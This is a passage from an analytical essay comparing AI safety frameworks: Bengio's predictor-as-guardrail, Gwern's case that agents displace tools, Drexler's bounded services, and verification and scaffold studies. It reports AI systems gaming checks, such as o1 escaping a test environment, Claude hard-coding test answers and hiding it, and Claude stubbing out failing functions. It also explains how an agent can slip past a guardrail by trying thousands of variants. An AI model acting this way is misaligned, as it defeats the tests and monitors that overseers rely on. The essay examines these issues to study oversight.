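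A more basic gap is how to sort texts into claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting must achieve but give no finished method. It should treat a record as a claim when in doubt, but it must accept some measurements as facts, and the forged temperature records from the vaccine plant would look like measurements. The paper proposes checking data quality and being cautious when the evidence is weak.

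In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no test of a working Scientist AI. It listed papers on the theory and an experiment on whether existing language models notice changes to their internal signals. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to LawZero (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA had already donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating core components, and Canada and Germany had promised up to CAD $300 million in September.

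LawZero's first product may differ a good deal from the Scientist AI design. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail to attach to existing commercial models, with a completely new model "maybe at the end". The Scientist AI paper says developers should not start from an existing language model. If the first guardrail is built from one, it might still work well, but the theorem would not cover it.

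### Whether good prediction needs a goal

Science requires experiments as well as explanations of existing data. Two things may rise and fall together without either causing the other, and often the only way to check for a cause is to change one and see whether the other changes. A predictor that never acts could not do this itself, which might limit what it can discover. Bengio replies that he means a theoretical scientist, who explains the results of other people's experiments and can later help plan new ones. The scaffold could also run simulations and give the predictor the results as context for the current question. This seems workable as long as someone is willing to do the experiments, though it may be slower than letting an agent do them.

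Finding an explanation also requires search. To prove a hard theorem, a system has to try approaches, abandon them and perhaps return to them later. Soares would expect a system that does this well to keep steering towards outcomes in general. Bengio and colleagues allow learned components to choose searches and calculations, provided that these choices are judged by how well the results fit the data and never by their effect on the world. The system may therefore contain something like a goal, but that goal would be confined to a calculation.

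It is unclear whether a very powerful search would stay confined. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain a hidden process that gives sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that this process would either show up in the explanations or have to make many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. Their reply depends on the argument that C and R are small.

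When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the predictor's statements might drift. "The filter is safe" could come to mean something closer to "an inspector would call the filter safe". He has arguments that this should not happen but cannot rule it out. He suggests testing whether the predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. That would catch odd meanings but might miss this one, which ordinary models may share because they learn from what people say.

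### Whether it can compete

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. This claim is about one design, and it does not show that the design will keep up with models that developers train by reward.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor without goals loses nothing in principle compared with an ordinary language model. Their sorted data keep all the information in the original texts, so a good enough predictor could recover the ordinary model's next-word predictions. They have not tested whether training achieves this in practice.

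A predictor without goals would also need to do more than match next-word prediction, because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. The predictor could learn some of the same things from proofs and program outputs, which count as facts. Skills such as operating a computer for a whole day would be harder to learn this way, because models learn them largely by acting and seeing what works. Gwern argues that acting makes systems smarter in general. If he is right, a pure predictor would start at a disadvantage.

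A predictor used as a guardrail avoids some of this competition because it does not have to do the work itself. It could watch a model such as Claude or Gemini and block actions that are too risky. This looks like the most promising use of a predictor, and it would fit easily among the monitors in Drexler's architecture. But the guardrail would still have to understand a more capable agent's plans well enough to predict their consequences.

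### Whether anyone can turn it into an agent

A short program could turn a predictor into an agent. It could list 1,000 possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to bring $1 million into a certain account, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. The whole system would pursue money even though the predictor has no goals. Kokotajlo's warning that predictors are easy to convert into agents applies here, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent such use.

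They answer that the goal would then be in the program's code, where people can find it, and that the guardrail could block harmful actions. This is an improvement on a goal hidden in a network's weights. However, the guardrail is also part of the scaffold, so anyone with a copy of the predictor can run it without the guardrail.

An agent may also get past a guardrail that is still in place. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent tries 3,000 variants of a harmful action, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply by trying variants until one passes. Bengio said in his talk that developers will have to design agents that do not exploit the guardrail's weaknesses, and that he has plans for this. He also said that society should decide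 which harms the guardrail blocks, preferably through democracy.

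## The case that agents will displace tools

A safe tool does little good if everyone uses agents instead. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that they will, because he expects agents to be cheaper, faster and more intelligent. The "want" in his title is a figure of speech for the pressure on people who build and buy AI to choose agents.

### Time spent waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a person's step takes a share h of the total time, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole process then runs

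1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast as before. However large s becomes, this never exceeds 1/h.

| Speed-up of everything else | Whole process, if the person takes 50% | Whole process, if the person takes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.82 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 5.26 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.17 times |
| No limit | 2 times | 10 times |

Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the decision, which is a severe disadvantage against a rival with no person in the loop. The case for removing the person also gets stronger as AI improves. Removing someone who takes 10% of the time initially makes the process 1.1 times as fast, but once everything else runs 100 times as fast, removing the same person makes it 12 times as fast. Gwern infers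 that firms may switch even to a machine that is worse than the person in many other respects.

But the law applies only to the time that machines spend waiting. Builders and suppliers spend most of the vaccine plant's 22 months pouring concrete and making steel tanks. If the board's decisions hold up the work for four weeks in total, removing the board would save about 4% of the time. A monitoring system that checks the work while it continues adds no delay. The argument is therefore strong for trading but much weaker for projects that depend on slow physical work.

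People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which each player could use a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let programs suggest the moves and won by choosing well among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess makes the case for removing people look unusually strong, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a governing board choosing between one large plant and two small ones also has to decide what its goals are.

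Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice. Drivers, for example, want directions only so that they can arrive. He also cites YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes into account how a recommendation affects what the viewer does later. A lead researcher called the switch YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. YouTube still counts as a tool by Karnofsky's test, because viewers can refuse every suggestion, but it now selects suggestions for their effect on people.

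### Systems that choose what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. Suppose a laboratory knows only that a filter's seal fails somewhere between 100 and 200 degrees, and wants to find the temperature to the nearest 0.1 degrees. If the staff fix all the tests in advance, they need about 1,000. A program that picks each temperature after seeing the last result can halve the range every time, so it needs only 10. In general, choosing each test this way can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

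Gwern finds similar gains throughout AI. Networks do better when they can focus on the relevant parts of an input or compute for longer on hard problems. Programs can also search for better network designs. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman. Self-play also exposes a program to strategies so bad that no person would try them, which a model that has seen only human games may handle very poorly.

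Most of these choices are made entirely inside the computer. AlphaGo could play itself in training and still serve as a tool that recommends moves to a person. The laboratory staff could run the ten tests themselves and use the program only to suggest temperatures, which is how Karnofsky thought a tool should get new data. Gwern's argument is convincing about how to train a system but much less relevant to whether the finished system should act without approval. The exception is a system that must learn from thousands of real experiments a day, because the 1/h limit then applies to the learning too.

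### Whether an agent can always act as a tool

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it can match any tool where other actions are useless and outperform it where they help. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it will operate long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

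These assumptions can fail where mistakes are rare and expensive. Suppose a purchasing agent at the vaccine plant can order parts without asking anyone. In 99 cases out of 100 this saves $1,000, but in the other case the agent orders the wrong part and loses $200,000. Ordering without asking therefore loses an average of 0.01 × $200,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010 per order, so the agent should always ask. But there is a 37% chance that it will see no failure in its first 100 orders, and it would then conclude that asking is a waste of time. After 500 orders the chance of no failure is below 1%, but by then the agent has on average made five bad orders and lost $1 million on them. If records from other plants existed, the agent could learn from those mistakes instead of its own.

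The proof also covers only how well each system scores. Someone who buys a tool may want assurance that it will not act, and an agent that has learned to hold back gives weaker assurance than a program that cannot place an order. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train, but he expects them to win anyway as computers get faster and tasks get harder.

### Plans and training that produce agents

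Even a planning tool might lead people to create an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner controls. One of these resources is the AI itself, which may be more useful than all the others, so the best plan for almost any goal could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without stating it, by having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

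One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still contain an agent. He is right, but people still have to accept the plan. The vaccine plant's board could rule out in advance any plan that gives the planning model control over purchases. The risk is greater if the board has no such rule and such plans really are cheaper. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This danger seems more realistic because it doesn't require a cunning plan or a single large mistake.

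Yudkowsky and Soares think developers may get agents whether or not they choose to build them. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. They point to OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code that merely returned the answers the tests expected and, according to users, hid that it had done so. Nobody had asked for such behaviour, but training rewards cheating that goes unnoticed.

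These cases are good evidence that training can produce persistence and cheating within a task, but weaker evidence that it can produce a drive that lasts beyond the task. Such a drive would threaten Drexler's framework most.

### How much of the ability still comes from prediction

Barak replied to Gwern that prediction from fixed data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, because a model cannot take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. His 2023 estimate that the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation was based on this reasoning.

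That share has since fallen a long way. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of language models' energy use, found that reinforcement learning took 17% of the computation in one full training pipeline, and predicts that reinforcement learning's share will grow. Genewein and colleagues write that the stages after general pretraining, the initial training in prediction, have started to use more computation than pretraining itself. These later stages often consist of reinforcement learning but also include training on carefully selected data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For one very small model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. When little computation is available, nearly all of it should go to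 pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak predictor.

A share of computation is only a rough guide to where ability comes from. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test settings differed, so small gaps mean little. But SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes the same pattern at OpenAI, where 18 months of improvements came from further training of a single base model,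 GPT-4o.

The part of Barak's claim that still holds is that reinforcement learning needs a good predictor to start from. Ord's finding that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently would also favour prediction. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data and that efficiency has probably improved since o1 and o3.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested how Drexler could answer Gwern. In Drexler's scheme, one service could select training data and another could design networks, so a translation system would get better without making these choices itself. Shah still leaned towards Gwern's view, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. Today's systems do not settle the disagreement. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation among AI agents is often superficial, since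 many are the same general model with different prompts, and that the gains often come from running many copies at once.

### A program of 535,000 lines in 11 days

AI companies began promoting agents heavily in 2025. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" within the year. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026, a company that helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models was working mostly on the reinforcement learning that such agents depend on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development.

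Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) shows in detail what agents can now do. Sumner created Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript programs. It was 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept crashing it. In May 2026 he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move the whole program to Rust, a language that rules out many such errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

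Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume that the code was wrong. The copies then fixed about 16,000 Rust compiler errors and worked through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped, tried the program himself and merged the code.

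Within two minutes of starting, the copies of Claude were disrupting one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to ban the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this kind of cheating, but in this case the framework caught it.

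Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, roughly 33 times as long as it took the agents. It cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days, but they rarely had to wait for him. Gergely Orosz reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. At one minute each, approving the 6,502 sets of changes would have taken Sumner 108 hours, or more than 13 eight-hour days.

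Bun's port to Rust was good but not flawless. Sumner lists 19 known faults that it introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that it fixed. Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the quality of Bun's code had worried his team for years, and a faithful translation would carry over much of any poor design. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026), Lockwood pointed out on 27 July that Bun had not officially released the Rust version, and that its bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July. But Willison (2026) had already found the new code in Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices.

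Orosz thinks others can repeat the method if they have an engineer who knows the program well, very thorough tests and a large budget. Many tasks lack such tests.

### Preferred and necessary

All this is strong evidence that people prefer agents for carrying out work, but not that they need agents for everything. The port needed software that could edit files and run tests without waiting for approval, not a system that chose its own projects or kept going after the tests passed. Sumner set the goal, designed the process with Claude's help and decided when to merge. Drexler's architecture already uses agents for bounded tasks like this one, so the port fits his account as well as Gwern's. So far, agents have displaced tools mostly in execution, and people still made most of the planning decisions in Anthropic's study of coding sessions.

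Agents come closest to being necessary where decisions must be made faster than people can make them, as in trading, but much of that necessity comes from competition. If every trading firm kept a person in the loop, none would be at a disadvantage, but each would gain by being the first to remove that person. A law requiring all firms to keep a person in the loop could remove this incentive.

Gwern expects buyers to choose agents unless agents are considerably worse than tools, and he accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. How far the change goes depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose the vaccine plant spends $2,000 per batch on its quality officer, and once in every 10,000 batches the officer stops a contaminated one that software alone would have released. If such a batch would do $100 million of damage, the officer prevents an average loss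 of $10,000 per batch, far more than the officer costs. But if patients bear 90% of the damage, the officer saves the company only $1,000 per batch, so the company would profit from letting the software decide.

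## The objection that the frameworks take too much human engineering

Before anyone can work inside a framework, people must divide the task into parts, decide what each part does and what it passes to the others, write specifications for the results, and build checks that catch bad ones. When the task changes, they have to redo much of this. If the vaccine plant switches to a vaccine that spoils unless it stays frozen, its engineers need new storage limits, valve software and tests. They also have to find out which existing parts the change affects.

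Critics object to both the amount of human engineering these frameworks take and the quality of the resulting designs. A competitor who gives the whole job to a single capable agent can skip most of that engineering and have a working system sooner. And if people are bad at dividing up work, a structure they design would perform worse than one a machine learns, even if designing it took no effort.

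Drexler expects AI systems to do much of the engineering themselves, as they did when they drafted the plant's specification. This reduces the human effort needed. But people still have to approve the structure, so it has to be one they can understand, and critics doubt that such structures can compete.

### Parts that are too strong or too weak

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, framed the objection as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a 2019 post on his blog Thinking Complete. He argued that services get harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

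Ngo doubted that dividing the work finely would avoid this problem, and gave his own post as an example. He wrote it from an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from essays and conversations and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split that understanding among several services, or how a service that had it would pass it to another that wrote essays. He accepted that an advanced AI might have separate parts inside it. But he thought that parts whose roles people can specify, or even understand, would be less competitive than parts that form freely during training, because nobody knows how the best mental structures work. Drexler can't drop the requirement that each service has a known task, because without it each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

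Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, merging them is more efficient. Something also has to combine the services for each new task. This overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to work long enough to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its task would be hard to keep bounded. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too, in which case they disagree about how well the divided version would compete.

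Ngo's essay example looks different now that Claude has summarised Drexler's essays. One general model took in the whole series, so nobody had to split up the work of understanding it. That fits Ngo's point about shared abilities, but the task was still bounded and Drexler had the final say. Using a strong general model in a narrow role avoids relying on weak parts, but people then have to limit and check that model.

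Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's argument. He expected AI services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of those jobs, and he thought superintelligent systems made of services were much less likely than unified agents to cause a catastrophe.

Nate Soares has put a starker dilemma to Drexler. Either the separate systems lack what is essential to intelligence and can't do the work that matters, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of controlling a generally intelligent machine. Ngo's dilemma is a matter of degree, so some level of power might be both safe enough and useful enough, but Soares's dilemma allows no such middle level. One reply in the discussion was that Drexler's argument never required weak systems, because it relies on collusion being hard for very capable systems. Another was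 to let the powerful system design things and check its designs against formal specifications. The person who suggested this conceded that unaided people would struggle to write the formal model of the world that the checks need.

### Seventy years of lost bets on human knowledge

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical case for expecting human designs to lose in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Early vision researchers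 wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and neural networks have since replaced those programs.

Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Researchers build what they know into a system, which helps at first and pleases them, but progress later levels off. Then a method that uses more computing power for search or learning overtakes theirs. He thinks this keeps happening because researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, even though its cost has been falling exponentially.

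A scaffold that tells a model how to divide a job contains its designers' knowledge of the job, so it too may become less useful as models improve. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) says this will probably happen to complex scaffolds, and adds that effective scaffolds often suit only one model and take extensive engineering. The paper gives these points as the reason for training better models instead, but does not test them.

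However, Sutton's examples concern procedures, meaning instructions for doing a task well. They provide little evidence about limits on what a system may do or about whose approval it needs. The chess program that beat Kasparov still followed the rules of chess and played to a clock. People also supplied the target in all of Sutton's examples, such as winning the game or recognising the right word. A $12 million cap on spending for steel tanks doesn't rely on a theory of how to buy tanks, so better learning can't make it obsolete. The bitter lesson is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will keep dividing up the work better than machines, but it gives little reason to expect limits and approvals to disappear.

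### What it cost to check one program completely

Checks also take human effort, and the best measurements of that effort come from before AI did such work. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and controls which programs can communicate. It had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of lower-level code. In 2009 its developers reported a formal proof that the C code did what its specification required.

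Before the C code, they wrote a detailed specification that a computer could run, and then a more abstract one of how the kernel should respond to every request. Using a proof-checking program, they showed that the C code never does anything the detailed specification forbids, and that the detailed specification never allows anything the abstract one forbids. The kernel therefore can't crash or enter an infinite loop, whatever the programs running on it do. People had already found 16 faults in the C code by using it and adapting it to another type of processor, and the proof work uncovered another 144.

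The guarantee held only if the hardware, the lower-level code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof also left out 1,200 lines of code, mostly for starting the machine. And no proof could show that the specification described what users wanted.

The seL4 proof and its supporting material came to about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. The blogger microkerneldude complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that people misuse these figures. Some of the proofs were generated automatically, so people wrote only 165,000 lines by hand. About nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and the other 11 went into seL4 itself.

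The developers expected a similar kernel to take eight person-years with the same methods, six of them for the proof. Ordinary development of seL4, without any proof, would have taken four person-years by a standard formula. Conventional high-security certification would have cost $87 million by the industry's rule of thumb, and given much less assurance. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the cost of the verified kernel at about five times that of good ordinary engineering, which is affordable for an aircraft but too expensive for most software.

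Changing the kernel meant changing the proof, and the amount of new code was a poor guide to the work involved.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to update the proof |
|---|---|
| A request that combines several existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Temporary permissions to reply to a message | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts and separate memory areas for programs | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Adding the temporary permissions changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof. seL4 gives programs permissions to use particular resources, and the proof relied on careful rules for creating and deleting them. The new permissions appeared in the middle of an operation and disappeared after a single use. This broke several of those rules, so the developers had to revise them and prove the new versions for the whole kernel.

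### Why the proof grows faster than the program

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. For example, a permission must never point to memory that now holds something else. The developers proved more than 150 invariants. Suppose, for simplicity, that each operation adds one invariant and that every operation must preserve every invariant. Ten operations then require 10 × 10 = 100 checks, and 20 operations require 400. Adding an eleventh operation requires 21 new checks, because it must preserve all 11 invariants and the ten old operations must preserve the new one.

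*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found a similar relationship in real proofs. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement proved, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the data covered 15,018 statements. Klein and colleagues add that specifications grow in proportion to code, and effort in proportion to proof length. Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the program's size.

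The quadratic pattern is a tendency rather than a law. The three measurements covered different parts of the project, and the pattern was clear only after the researchers ignored unnecessary detail in the statements. A later study of about 200 entries in a public archive of proofs found a good fit for only about 50, though the best fits were mostly proofs about software.

Dividing a program can reduce the effort of verifying it. microkerneldude calculates this for a specification of size S split into k equal, independent parts. Verifying each part takes (S/k)² effort, so verifying all k parts takes k × (S/k)² = S²/k. With ten parts, the total is a tenth of the effort needed to verify the program whole. This supports Drexler's preference for small bounded tasks, provided that the parts are independent. In practice, the specifications of the parts add up to more than the original, and someone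 must also prove that the parts work together.

seL4 itself is very hard to divide, because almost every part of it depends on the others. microkerneldude jokes that a microkernel is what remains once you have pulled out all the easy bits. Division helps least with the tightly connected core of a problem, where Ngo would expect the trouble to be. A vaccine plant has similar connections. A change in the temperature of one tank may affect the cleaning schedule, the valve software and the tests for sterility.

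Few frameworks need a proof this thorough, since ordinary inspections and tests are good enough for most work. When one does, people can often prove that the limits hold without proving that everything inside them is safe. Klein and colleagues describe an autonomous helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4, with the much larger Linux operating system in a separate compartment. Testers acting as attackers started with full control of Linux but could not escape the compartment to harm the rest of the system. Nobody had to prove that Linux was safe. Strong AI systems need this kind of containment, which may now take much less human effort because AI can write proofs and people can reuse one design many times.

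### Whether structure still helps

Several studies from 2026 test whether human designs do worse in practice. Nearly all measure how well a system performs, so their implications for safety have to be inferred.

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of fixed workflows against an agent that plans its own steps. Over about six weeks, a team made up mostly of current or future master's students wrote a workflow by hand for each of 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health and planning. Each workflow called ordinary programs or a language model at set points, and gave the model only the information needed for that step. The team compared these workflows with an agent that had the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but decided for itself what to do next.

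The fixed workflows scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.56 for the agents, and cost less than half as much to run ($0.70 per 100 examples, compared with $1.66). The agents did better on seven of the 19 tasks, but the workflows, which students built in six weeks, usually beat an agent free to plan its own steps. A fixed workflow is also safer in one respect, because people can read in advance which steps it will take.

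DeepSeek-V3.1 is well behind the best models, and a stronger one might need less help. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested this with two OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs. Rodionov compared a general agent with one whose scaffold he had designed for these games. The specialised scaffold sorted the agent's records by level and attempt, made the agent keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted the game after a loss. The general agent had the tools to do all of this itself, and the specialised scaffold gave no extra information about the rules.

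| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | General agent with automatic restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The specialised scaffold's advantage fell from about 18 points to 7 as the model improved and its effort increased, as Pi and colleagues would expect. But by then the general agent scored 91, leaving only nine points to gain, and the specialised scaffold gained three quarters of them. With the weakest setting, it gained only 28% of the points the general agent had missed. Procedures designed by people clearly still helped in these games.

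The specialised agent also used more computation. By Rodionov's measure, it cost 46% more than the general one at the strongest setting and about four and a half times as much at the weakest. He could not tell how much of the benefit came from better procedures and how much from more thinking.

The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart, but its scores still rose by between a third and three fifths of the gap to the specialised agent when a script took over that decision. People who want a rule to work reliably, for safety or other reasons, may therefore do better to put it in ordinary code than in the model's instructions. The experiment didn't measure disobedience, though. A safety limit would have to make the forbidden action impossible, whereas here only an instruction told the agent not to restart the game itself.

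The general agent in the table also had an instruction to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. This instruction raised average scores at all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.3 points, compared with an instruction to keep working. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but made little consistent difference on practical computer tasks. So telling an agent to pause when it is unsure need not make it less capable. However, an automatic reminder answered each report at once, so the tests did not measure the delay when an agent waits for a person.

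### Whether people find the best structure

People may design structures that help and still miss better ones. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading human-designed scaffolds for fixing software faults, all using GPT-4o on the same 300 problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems and the other four solved between 102 and 119 each, so the choice of scaffold made a large difference to the same model. Between them, the five scaffolds solved 184 problems, but only 52 were solved by all five.

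Hao and colleagues conclude that even the best human design left 37 solvable problems unsolved. This probably exaggerates the design's faults, because the best scaffold had one attempt at each problem while the five scaffolds together had five. A scaffold with a 50% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. The study would have needed to run the best scaffold five times to show how many of the 37 failures were bad luck.

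Claude Opus 4.5 then revised the scaffold. It read records of a weaker model's attempts, worked out why they had succeeded or failed, and edited the instructions, tools and notes that the weaker model used. It learned from about 20 practice problems in each area and kept changes that seemed useful beyond a single problem. Across 13 tests, the resulting scaffolds had an average score of 66.2, compared with 60.1 for the best human-designed method. But the human-designed methods were general techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and were not built for these particular tasks. When the weaker model did the editing, its scaffolds did not beat the human designs in most areas.

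Kumar and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they had built their own workflows for the tasks. These averaged 0.55 on eight of the tasks. They then had strong models write or revise the workflows using several methods, all of which did better on average. The best reached 0.76, though this is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of several rounds as judged on the same questions. A method without this problem still reached 0.67. This is good evidence for Ngo's claim that learned structures beat the ones people specify, at least when the people are students with six weeks to do the work. Ngo had also feared that competitive structures would be impossible to understand, but the learned workflows were ordinary programs that people could in principle read.

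### What learning may remove

For three of the eight tasks, the learning methods produced programs that used neither a language model nor the tools the designers had provided. Some of these programs were hundreds of steps long, and most also worked on new examples. On a meeting-scheduling task, a learned program raised the score from 0.37 to 1.00 without calling a language model. Kumar and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking and leave auditing learned workflows to later research.

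Ignoring an unnecessary tool does no harm, and here it produced better programs, but ignoring a safety check would be dangerous. Suppose the vaccine plant's workflow sends every batch through an extra contamination test, which about one batch in 10,000 fails. If a learning method is trained on records of 1,000 batches, there is a 90% chance that none of them failed the test. The test then costs money and never improves the score, so the method will drop it. This can happen without any deception or wish to escape control, because the records contain no evidence that the test matters.

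Designers can prevent this by putting the test where the learning method can't edit it. Hao and colleagues' method already has this limit. It can rewrite a model's instructions and tools, but people supply the practice problems, the tests that check the answers, and the sealed environment where the programs run. Its designers also keep every version of the scaffold, so people can see what has changed.

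On this evidence, people don't need to design every step of the work, and a framework that requires them to will often perform worse. They do need to design the scoring, the limits and the checks against rare disasters, because a learning method either requires these as inputs or has nothing in its learning process that would preserve them. This is a modest amount of extra work for a program like Bun, which already has over a million checks, but it is more for a vaccine plant, where people must first work out which disasters could happen.

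## How reuse of a solved design changes the cost

Experts may need months to work out which disasters could strike a vaccine plant, but the designers of the next plant can start from the experts' list. People can also copy specifications, limits, tests and proofs with almost no effort. So whether a framework takes too much human engineering depends on how often people can reuse it as well as how hard it was to design.

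### Spreading one effort over many uses

Suppose people spend a fixed cost F on producing and checking a design, then use it N times. Each use has a running cost c and a chance p of a failure that costs L. The average cost of a use is

F/N + c + pL.

If F is $10 million, its share is $1 million per use at ten uses and $10 per use at a million.

Spending more on care should also make failures rarer. A simple assumption is that every extra amount k spent on care cuts the chance of failure by the same factor:

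p = p0 · e^(−F/k).

Here p0 is the chance of failure without any care, and e is about 2.72. Spending k reduces the chance to 37% of p0, and spending 2k reduces it to 14% of p0.

To find the best outlay, compare an extra dollar of care with what it saves. The expected loss over all N uses is N·p0·L·e^(−F/k), and an extra dollar reduces this loss by a fraction 1/k. The dollar pays for itself as long as the expected loss is more than k. Setting the loss equal to k and solving for F gives

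F* = k · ln(N·p0·L/k).

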